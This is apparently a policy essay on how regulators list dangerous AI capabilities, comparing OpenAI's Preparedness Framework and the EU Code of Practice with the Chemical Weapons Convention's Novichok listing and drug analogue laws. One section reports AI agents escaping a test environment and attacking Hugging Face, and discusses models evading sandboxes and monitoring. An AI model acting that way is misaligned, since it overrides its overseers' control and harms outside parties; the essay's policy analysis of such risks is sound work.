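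OpenAI's reclassification of nuclear and radiological capabilities is more troubling. OpenAI explains that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and scarce materials, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. That is a fair reason for a company not to promise tests it can't run, and OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. But copying the measurability criterion into a legal exemption would be a mistake, since a danger could then stay off the list because nobody knew how large it was. A legislature can require permission for a system before a reliable test exists, and use the application to learn more about the danger.

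The 2025 revision also split the older category of model autonomy. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to the research list because their threat models were not mature enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Misalignment risks are those from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

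### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and wrote that it needed to go beyond the current version. It announced stricter isolation of its research systems, wider monitoring and more alignment training, but named no new risk category.

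On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised set of categories by then. It has kept using the existing ones, and in *Path to Astra* it designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

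The attack combined hacking, which OpenAI tracked, with unauthorised action by agents, which fits the research categories on autonomy and undermining safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring. The incident therefore gives some reason to think that OpenAI was wrong to leave autonomy on the research list and that its safeguards covered too little of the work, but little reason to think that the categories omitted a hazard. OpenAI said that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools.

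### Whether the search finds anything

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers some evidence about the Code's duty to search. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the Code and the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. From this assessment, OpenAI arrives at the same four categories of risk that the Code specifies.

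OpenAI's entries on cyber offence and CBRN follow the Code almost word for word. Its entry on loss of control adds the crimes listed in SB 53. OpenAI has defined three capability tiers for each of these three risks, though most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. It has defined none for harmful manipulation, where its approach is also "exploratory" and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It reports no risks beyond those the Code names.

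A single company's summary is weak evidence about the duty itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful search has a 40 per cent chance of finding a fifth risk and a perfunctory search has a 5 per cent chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then read one framework without a fifth risk, would put the chance that the search was perfunctory at 61 per cent. If five developers had searched independently, either all carefully or all perfunctorily, and none had found a fifth risk, the chance that the searches were perfunctory would be 91 per cent. Developers read each other's frameworks, so five similar documents would be weaker evidence than that.

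One innocent explanation is that the named risks are broad. Loss of control came to cover automated AI research when the drafters removed its separate entry, and it could also cover sandbagging and autonomous replication. Most dangers from malicious users or disobedient models probably fit one of the four. But the four do not cover accidents caused by a model that does what its operators ask, or harms such as the concentration of power. Samwald and colleagues mention both as examples, so a company that searches for risks would at least have to consider them.

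Companies also have a financial reason not to find a fifth risk. Each additional risk requires more scenarios, tests and monitoring, and a competitor that stops at four avoids the expense. OpenAI's use of one document for two laws may further discourage it from looking for one, because SB 53 doesn't require a search for other risks and the Code's four categories already cover SB 53's three routes to catastrophic risk.

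Or the search may have produced more than the public can see. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their full frameworks, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu they must submit a report on each model that documents how they identified its risks. They have to publish summaries only when this helps to reduce risks. A company might therefore have considered grid accidents at length and rejected them for good reasons without mentioning this in its public framework.

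The financial explanation seems the most likely for harms such as grid accidents, which are easy to think of and hard to dismiss. The AI Office can check this because it has had access to the documents, though the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The Office could ask signatories for the candidates they rejected and publish them without company names. Outsiders could then look for patterns, as they did with the US government's inventories of AI uses.

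### Who decides, and what the criteria add

Under the Code, signatories decide which further risks are systemic, and the AI Office assesses whether they have complied. The AI Office can also get a new hazard considered sooner, without changing the Code, by telling signatories about it. They must take the information into account when they compile their list of candidate risks, but they can still conclude that the hazard is not systemic.

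OpenAI makes all the decisions internally. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts may advise, but they cannot add a category or stop the company from removing one.

OpenAI's list is still better than a bare one because it has written criteria. Someone who wants OpenAI to track long-range autonomy knows which five points to prove, while a scientist worried about a pathogen missing from the American list of fifteen agents could not tell from it what evidence would get the pathogen added. The criteria also largely avoid the weakness Diver saw in lists of factors, because a risk has to meet all five and nobody has to weigh one against another. Words such as "plausible" and "feasible"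 still leave room for dispute.

The research categories can also reduce regulatory lag. OpenAI names those dangers in advance, works on tests for them, and mentions making autonomous replication a tracked category as a possible response. Most of the work of recognising the hazard would then be done before OpenAI listed it. OpenAI's criteria have no equivalent of Annex III's fixed areas, so a danger in a new field could qualify.

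### GPT-6 Cyber and the narrow systems

The Code applies to general-purpose models and the Preparedness Framework only to OpenAI's own products, so neither would cover a narrow system from a small company. Drafters could still base a carve-out on the risks the two documents list.

The entries on cyber offence fit the vulnerability finder well. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", whatever its stated purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model very similar to the finder. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core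 of a widely used operating system.

OpenAI rated the model Critical and offered it to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. Unlike the export entry on intrusion software, OpenAI's entry is not meant to separate attack tools from defensive ones. The company distinguishes between attackers and defenders later, when it decides who gets access. A permission regime could do the same by listing the capability and making customer vetting a condition of approval. A developer could not then escape the list by calling its product a defensive tool.

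The biological thresholds suit the protein-design model less well. A model that only proposes amino-acid sequences would give a novice little help, because it can't explain how to grow or handle anything, so it might stay below High. It might still help an expert create a new kind of threat, which is part of the Critical threshold. A regulator who borrowed only OpenAI's test for novices could therefore clear the model without checking it against the Critical threshold.

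The national grid controller could fail to qualify under OpenAI's criteria even if a long winter blackout killed thousands of people. Faulty software and human mistakes can already black out a country, so the harm may not be "net new". That criterion helps OpenAI focus on what its models add to existing dangers, but a carve-out for narrow systems would have to drop it or list the grid separately.

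## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a general standard, whereas companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice start from four named risks and then search for others. The convention's 193 member states have banned the use of any poison as a weapon. They use lists only to decide which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, so an unlisted poison is illegal as a weapon, but inspectors do not routinely look for it.

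The treaty took effect in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. Members first changed the treaty's lists after a 2018 attack in England with an unlisted nerve agent. The dates of each step are public, so the delay between the attack and the change is easy to measure.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II, in the text that OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same test applies to precursors, the ingredients of a toxic chemical. This is known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

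- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control within a country

The police may use tear gas on a riot, but an army that fires the same gas into enemy trenches breaks the treaty. The treaty lists the permitted purposes and bans all others. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, it never defines the forbidden purposes, so it can cover a new way of using poison without being amended.

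Most people who handle chemicals can apply this test easily, because a pesticide maker knows why it makes a pesticide. A developer deciding whether an AI system "could cause a catastrophe" has a much harder task, because it has to predict what strangers will do with the system. An outsider would also find it hard to check the pesticide maker's purpose. Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, asks in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* how officials can know what someone intends to do with a chemical. He wrote the 2022 study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

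The condition that types and quantities must be consistent with a permitted purpose partly addresses the risk that a holder will misstate that purpose. A laboratory that tests antidotes can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not several hundred kilograms, and an inspector can weigh the stock without having to judge the laboratory's intentions. This makes evasion by reframing harder than it is under Annex III of the EU AI Act, where classification depends heavily on the provider's own description of a system's purpose.

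### What the schedules add

The three lists are called schedules, and *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains how they differ. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their precursors. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Schedule 3 is for those that industry uses widely. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

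The treaty's schedules determine who has to report. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state that works with a Schedule 1 chemical must describe the facility, declare its activities every year, accept inspections and give notice of transfers to other members. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration and inspection.

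Members also have written criteria for adding a chemical. They must consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk, for instance because its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical (OPCW, 2019). They can therefore list a chemical before anyone has used it as a weapon, whereas the European Commission looked mainly for past incidents in its first review of Annex III.

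The treaty covers unlisted chemicals in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility as well as in its general ban. The definition includes plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals or any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It therefore combines a list with a catch-all clause that has a numerical limit an official can check. However, it exempts plants that can make less than one tonne, even though an assassination requires far less than that.

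### Why nobody listed the Novichoks earlier

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents. Costanzi and Koblentz attribute them to a secret Soviet programme during the Cold War, though Russia denies having researched or produced them. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, later published the agents' structures in a book, which Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009.

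The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered Novichok agents in 2011. As Kelle recounts, the published structures were inconsistent and the board could not verify any of them. Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules, and the states that knew most had reasons to keep quiet. The general ban also made it easier to do nothing, since any use of a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal.

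An AI regulator could face the same dilemma. To list a dangerous biological capability precisely, it may have to publish a description that helps someone acquire it.

### How members change a schedule

The treaty's *Article XV Amendments* contains two procedures. To amend the main text, a third of the members must first support a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote in favour with nobody against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment. Changes to the schedules follow a quicker procedure:

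1. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If no member objects to the recommendation within another 90 days, it becomes final.
4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

An undisputed change therefore takes about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days). If any member objects, all the members decide at their next annual conference. They try to reach consensus, but two-thirds of those voting can approve the change without it. A single state can delay an entry but, unlike a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto it.

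### From Salisbury to the new entries

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia of the attack, which Russia denied.

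| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Salisbury attack | 0 |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW reports that its laboratories have confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical | 39 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families for Schedule 1 | 226 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts | 270 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
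| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's package | 358 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal | 401 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals, without the fifth part of Russia's | 633 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 826 |

The first delay came partly from a misunderstanding. In April 2018 several states, including Russia, urged the OPCW's staff to prepare an amendment. According to Kelle, these states did not fully appreciate that a member had to propose it formally. Three members did so six months later.

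*OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) describes the Council's January decision as the first approval of a change to Schedule 1 since the treaty began. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Russia's own five-part package included a group of chemicals that OPCW staff judged did not meet the criteria. According to a Canadian diplomat, Russia refused to remove that group, and the Council rejected the whole package. Russia blamed the rejection on politics.

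Russia then objected to the joint proposal five days before the 90-day period ended, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals had to go to the Conference. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed group from its package, and in November the members adopted both proposals by consensus.

The entries took effect 826 days after the attack, a little over 27 months. It took 226 days for anyone to make a proposal, another 407 to reach a decision, and 193 more to notify members and give them time to prepare. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, so the objection delayed the process by about eight months. It also led to the addition of two entries from Russia's package that the joint proposal did not contain.

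The lag is much longer if it is measured from when people first knew of the hazard. It is about 11 years from the publication of Mirzayanov's book and more than 20 from when Western governments knew of the agents. Better deadlines would have shortened only the last part of that delay.

### What the general ban did in the meantime

The Salisbury attack was already illegal under the treaty when it happened. Britain took the case to the Executive Council nine days later and did not have to argue about whether the poison was on a list. OPCW experts collected samples and confirmed the chemical's identity within six weeks. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, and the EU later imposed sanctions on the suspected attackers. None of this required a change to Schedule 1. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, Russia could have argued that the agent was lawful.

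The ban was much less useful to inspectors. Until June 2020 no member state had to make routine declarations about laboratories working with the Salisbury agent or report transfers of it. The OPCW's laboratories also lacked reliable information for identifying other chemicals in the new families, and in March 2021 the Council approved adding reference data to the organisation's database.

The delay also gave governments time to remove evidence, because the new entries do not require members to declare facilities they have already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of a research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre. If it finished before the entries took effect, it did not have to declare the centre under them.

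Earlier listing probably would not have prevented the attack. A government willing to poison someone abroad would be unlikely to declare the laboratory that made the poison. Routine inspections are better at confirming that honest members' factories are still used only for permitted purposes, and at making hidden work riskier. To look for undeclared work, members can request a challenge inspection, which does not depend on the schedules. Kelle calls it the treaty's ultimate tool but doubts that using it over the poisonings would do more than increase tension.

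### Three hundred billion molecules

The three sponsors of the joint proposal listed whole families of chemicals instead of individual ones. Each family has a common core and four positions where the attached carbon chain can vary. Kelle counts 879 possible chains of up to ten carbon atoms, leaving out rings. Two positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, so they have 880 options each. The other two are interchangeable, which gives 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. The number of possible structures is therefore

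880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion.

If rings and salts count too, there is no theoretical limit. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules.

Listing families of chemicals makes it much harder to evade the controls by slightly altering a molecule. It also reduces the risk of publishing dangerous information, because a broad description need not reveal which members work best as weapons. Kelle notes that the example molecules in the joint proposal had never appeared in the open literature on Novichoks.

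Russia objected that many of the listed molecules might not be very toxic. That is a fair objection, but the over-inclusion matters little because the Scientific Advisory Board had found no current uses or commercial sources for any of the families it reviewed, so few honest chemists had anything to declare. Broad entries do little harm only when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make the things they cover. A similarly broad AI entry on "biological design" would affect thousands of honest chemists.

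Entries for families of chemicals are also harder to look up. A customs officer can search for a chemical's registry number, but billions of possible molecules have none. Kelle observes that a chemist can compare a molecule's structure with the family's description, but many of the people who enforce the treaty are not chemists. Researchers have designed software to make this comparison, but officials still need versions they can use routinely.

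### The gap that remained

The new entries do not treat all Novichoks alike:

| Entry in Schedule 1 | What it covers | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A large family of Novichoks | The three joint sponsors; Russia proposed a narrower version |
| 14 | A second large family, which reportedly includes the Salisbury agent | The three joint sponsors; Russia proposed a narrower version |
| 15 | One further Novichok | Russia |
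| 16 | Two families of carbamates, which are nerve agents unrelated to the Novichoks | Russia |

In April 2020, two months before the change took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that entry 15 left a loophole because it named only one molecule, and someone could make an unlisted close relative. They recommended listing that molecule's whole family, another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described, and more carbamates.

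In August 2020, less than three months after members had updated the schedules, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules but combined structural features of two of the new entries, 14 and 15. That description fits the second family that Costanzi and Koblentz had proposed adding.

The members could have prevented this gap by adding families of chemicals that a published source had already described. They could not have closed every gap this way, because an entry for a family covers small changes within a known design, but a chemical that combines two designs can still fall outside both entries. Kelle concludes more broadly that no list "will ever be complete", though he still considers the schedules useful for verification.

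Members also omitted precursors, adding all four new entries to part A and none to part B. Inspectors therefore gained no new duties to check these ingredients, which a plant may hold long before it makes any nerve agent. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls, has since added some Novichok precursors to its own list. The general purpose criterion also covers any precursor intended for a weapon, but an official has to discover that intention first.

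Britain and 44 other states formally questioned Russia about the Navalny case in October 2021. Russia sent documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their questions. The dispute was about who had used the poison and what evidence Russia would provide, so adding the agent to Schedule 1 would not have settled it.

### The frog toxin and AI in 2026

In February 2026 the members began arguing about another unlisted poison. Navalny had died in a Russian prison in February 2024. According to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту* (2026), experts from Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands analysed samples from his body. Their governments concluded that he died from epibatidine, a toxin found in the skin of a South American frog. Britain notified the OPCW and accused Russia of violating the treaty.

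Russia rejected the accusation that it poisoned Navalny. Its representative also argued that toxins like epibatidine fall under the treaty on biological weapons, so the OPCW should not discuss them (Gazeta.ru, *Россия отвергла обвинения в отравлении Навального*, 2026). This argument tries to evade the Chemical Weapons Convention by reframing the case as a matter for the other treaty, which has no inspectorate.

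The text of Article II gives the argument little support. It covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and Schedule 1 has always included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so a toxin can fall under both treaties. An AI carve-out should include similar wording, since the developer of a protein-design model might otherwise claim that the model falls under medical law instead.

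In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's October *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain supported a draft decision to create a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. The network would improve detection without changing the schedules. Britain also wanted members to update verification in light of new technology, including at their next review conference in 2028.

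Britain raised AI at the members' annual conference in November. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, said AI could help with peaceful chemistry and verification but could also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat". That passage did not propose an entry for AI-designed chemicals in the treaty's schedules. The agenda reported in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* covered the budget, elections and the treaty's implementation, and did not mention a change to the schedules.

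The treaty already bans AI-designed poisons as weapons, because the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II applies regardless of who or what designed the chemical. In 2022, a drug-design system proposed 40,000 possible warfare agents. None was a chemical weapon while it existed only as a computer file, but the ban would apply as soon as someone made one in order to harm people. However, inspectors would routinely look for it only if it fell within a listed family, and software can search for molecules outside those families.

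### Whether national law includes the criterion

The treaty binds states, which must pass their own laws to bind companies and individuals. Critics say that governments write the schedules into these laws but neglect the general purpose criterion. Where that is true, a person who makes an unlisted poison might break no chemical-weapons law, even though the state would violate the treaty by doing the same.

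Relying on lists is tempting because a ministry can copy a list into a licensing form, while enforcing a rule about intentions requires investigators who understand chemistry. Kelle notes that officials with general enforcement duties tend to favour lists. He urged the convention's members to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and clarify that it covers more than war between states.

But the complaint does not hold everywhere. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* copies the criterion into its definition of chemical weapons, including the condition about types and quantities. One statute cannot show what most states do, and a good definition does little if the police and customs service apply only the schedules. It would be better to count how many states have prosecuted or stopped someone over an unlisted chemical.

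National law can also add to the delay when members change a schedule. In 2020 the OPCW told governments that they would have to review their legislation to include the new entries. Canada was one of the three countries that had proposed the change, but the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the entries came into force for Canada, almost eight months after the international date. A state that has enacted the general criterion can at least prosecute someone for making a new poison as a weapon while its officials update the list.

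### A standard for the ban and a list for inspection

A legislature could divide an AI carve-out in the same way. A general clause would prohibit anyone from building, supplying or using an AI system to cause mass harm in any domain. A separate list would identify which developers must report to a regulator before they begin training. The general clause would apply even to developers who did not have to report.

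Suppose again that a new catastrophic hazard appears once every five years. If listing each one took 826 days, or 2.26 years, an average of 0.45 hazards would be waiting to be listed (0.2 × 2.26). Using any of them as a weapon would still be illegal, but the regulator might not know which developers were working on them.

A purpose test would allow the protein-design model if its developer really intended to make enzymes and vaccines. The regulator could compare that claim with the model's training data and abilities, much as inspectors consider the types and quantities of chemicals. If a vaccine model had been trained mainly to make toxins more potent, its developer would need to explain why. Quantity is less useful for judging models, because anyone with one copy can easily make a thousand more. The list could therefore treat such models like Schedule 2 chemicals, which have legitimate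 uses but still need monitoring.

The vulnerability finder could go on the same part of the list. The general clause would apply to a seller who supplied it for an attack, while an ordinary security company would only have to report.

A ban based on purpose does not fit the national grid controller, because its developer and operator both want to keep the power running. The general purpose criterion covers intended harm, but a blackout can be an accident. The legislature would need a standard based on the damage a failure could cause, and it could put national grid controllers on the inspection list without alleging that anyone meant to misuse them.

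## Drug schedules and laws against similar substances

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to list some nerve agents that very few people make. Drug regulators face the same kind of small chemical change in a busy market, where many sellers profit from variants not yet listed. Legislators have responded with clauses on similar substances, bans on whole chemical classes and, in Britain, a ban on supplying almost anything that affects the mind. The history of these laws provides the best-documented example of evasion by reframing.

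### One substance at a time

The American Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. As the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains, Schedule I is the strictest and covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. People may make or possess these drugs only for approved research. Congress can add a drug by passing a law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one through a formal rulemaking.

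Rulemaking is slow, so the DEA can also issue an emergency order temporarily placing a drug in Schedule I for two years if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. It can extend the order by a year while it works on a permanent listing. British ministers have a similar power, but their temporary orders last 12 months.

A schedule that names one molecule does not cover closely related ones. A chemist can swap one group of atoms for another to make a legally different substance, even if it feels much the same to users. Sellers can offer the new substance openly until officials notice it, identify it, gather evidence of harm and add it to the schedule, and by then the laboratory may be making another.

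The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) gives the number of new substances reported in Europe each year up to 2017. The EU's drugs agency gives the latest figure (EUDA, 2026).

| Year | Substances first reported in Europe |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 48 |
| 2012 | 74 |
| 2013 | 81 |
| 2014 | 101 |
| 2015 | 98 |
| 2016 | 66 |
| 2017 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 |

EUDA now monitors 1,050 substances. The agency suggested that the fall after 2015 might be due to new national laws and to controls in China, where many of the substances come from. Worldwide, *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's drugs office (UNODC), counts 755 new substances on the market in 2024, including 118 never reported before. Nine months earlier, UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) had given figures of 688 and 101 for the same year. Presumably some laboratories reported late,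 so even the count of new substances lags behind the market.

If 50 new substances appeared each year and a regulator needed six months to list each one, 25 would be waiting to be listed at any time, by the same calculation that gave 0.6 for catastrophic AI hazards. Emergency orders can shorten the queue, but no plausible procedure for listing molecules one at a time would eliminate it.

### The Analogue Act

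Congress tried to solve this problem in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, a catch-all clause for the schedules. The Supreme Court's opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, sets out what makes a substance an analogue:

- Its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

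If the seller intends an analogue for human consumption, the courts must treat it as a Schedule I drug. The Act joins the parts of its definition of an analogue with "or", so on one reading a similar effect would be enough, and any strong sedative could be an analogue whatever its chemical structure. In *McFadden*, the government accepted that it had to prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, real or claimed.

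In law, the Act removes the regulatory lag, because it covers a new compound from the day someone first sells it. In practice, nobody knows for certain whether a compound is an analogue until a jury has heard chemists argue about it, and the verdict does not settle the matter for the next trial. The Justice Department has called these prosecutions fact-intensive and burdensome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). This complaint follows from Kaplow's argument, since working out a compound's status again in each case is wasteful when hundreds of people sell it. DEA has kept listing individual drugs even though the Act may already cover them.

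### "Not for human consumption"

Sellers exploited the requirement that a substance be intended for human consumption by denying that intent on the packet. Stephen McFadden supplied white powders to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, where customers bought them as "bath salts". Many of his labels read "not for human consumption". Some also listed controlled substances and stated that the product contained none of them or their analogues.

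A jury convicted McFadden on all nine counts despite his labels, because the Analogue Act depends on what the seller intends and a label is only one piece of evidence of intent. He had given his products names like "Speed" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store paid him $15 a gram and charged its customers $30 to $70, which are high prices for a bath product. The labels may have hurt his defense, since a seller who copies the Act's wording onto a packet has probably read the Act.

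McFadden's appeal concerned what he had to know about the powders. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effects and meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the prosecution must prove the seller knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can show that he knew the law controlled the substance as a scheduled drug or an analogue, even if he didn't know which substance it was. Or it can show that he knew the features that make the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

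The Court rejected the government's argument that a defendant only had to know the substance was illegal under some law. It also rejected McFadden's claim that a defendant had to know the substance's chemistry and effects, and his argument that the Act would otherwise be unconstitutionally vague. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

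Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, which are both cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, though only hydrocodone is controlled. His point is strongest for obscure compounds, where someone may know exactly what is in the packet without knowing whether it is legal.

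The ruling makes it easier to convict a chemist than a shopkeeper, because the chemist knows the substance's structure. An equivalent rule for AI would discourage developers from testing their models, because a company that never measured its model's capabilities could claim not to know that the model had the features that brought it under the law. Export law deals with this by treating awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge of it. A permission regime could instead require developers to run the tests.

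### Listing a whole class

Around 2016, new variants of fentanyl began to appear faster than DEA could list them. Fentanyl is a very strong painkiller with accepted medical uses, so it is in Schedule II, but illicit fentanyl and related drugs have killed many people. On 6 February 2018, DEA used an emergency order to put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" into Schedule I.

The order defined the class by five ways of altering the fentanyl molecule. One is to replace the N-propionyl group, a short chain attached to the molecule, with another group of the same chemical type. Any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes belongs to the class, unless a schedule already names it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the class contains thousands of chemicals.

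The DEA could not easily make the emergency order permanent through its usual procedure, apparently because nobody knew what most of the chemicals did. Congress extended the order several times and eventually passed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025. By then the temporary listing had lasted almost seven and a half years. The new law lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that belong to the class, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it is not on the list. A clause like this lets regulators give examples without creating loopholes.

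Researchers object that the law bans compounds based on structure alone, including some that nobody has ever made. A small change to a molecule can make it far more potent or leave it with no effect. Campaign groups pointed out in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2023) that some of the substances may be harmless or medically useful, and that an earlier version of the bill had no "offramp" for them. The final law has no fast procedure for removing them either, though DEA can still use its ordinary process. Rival bills would have provided a quicker one, and one of them would also have let courts resentence people convicted over a drug that officials later removed from the schedule.

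Congress made research easier. A scientist who already has a licence for Schedule I or II drugs, and whose project has certain kinds of federal funding or approval, can start work 30 days after notifying DEA. This helps scientists discover which compounds are harmless, but the discovery doesn't by itself change the compounds' legal status.

The class is also too narrow for its purpose, because it omits dangerous opioids that are not chemically related to fentanyl, such as the nitazenes. A 2019 bill would have defined the class by function, covering every drug that acts on the same receptor in the body. That would have included morphine, so the drafters would have needed exceptions for medicines. DNA suppliers face much the same choice between screening for resemblance and screening for function.

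It is hard to establish whether the class ban reduced supply. Timothy Westlake, an emergency physician who described himself as the ban's primary architect, told Congress that it was meant to prevent deaths by stopping traffickers from creating new variants (Westlake, 2023). The sentencing figures are consistent with the ban having worked this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* records two people sentenced for trafficking in the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. But several cases were still pending, and traffickers with plenty of ordinary fentanyl may have had little use for variants. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) drew no causal conclusion, as Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out, partly because the ban was so recent. China, a major source of the drugs, had also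 banned the class in the meantime.

### Britain's general definition

Britain also lists drugs, under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, but in 2016 it added a much broader law. The Psychoactive Substances Act bans producing, supplying or importing any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless it is exempt. A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects someone's mental functioning or emotional state. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls.

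The 2016 Act sets a general ban and lists the exceptions, the reverse of Annex III of the EU AI Act. Altering a molecule does not avoid the ban if the result still affects the mind. Labelling a product as not for human consumption also gives a supplier little protection, because being reckless about whether someone would take it for its effects is enough for liability. Possession is legal except in prisons and other places of custody.

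Someone still has to prove that a new substance is psychoactive. Forensic scientists must match a seized sample to a reference standard, and if nobody has tested the compound before, the police have to commission laboratory tests before deciding whether to prosecute. Sellers of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, argued that such tests did not prove an effect in people, but several Crown Court judges ruled against them.

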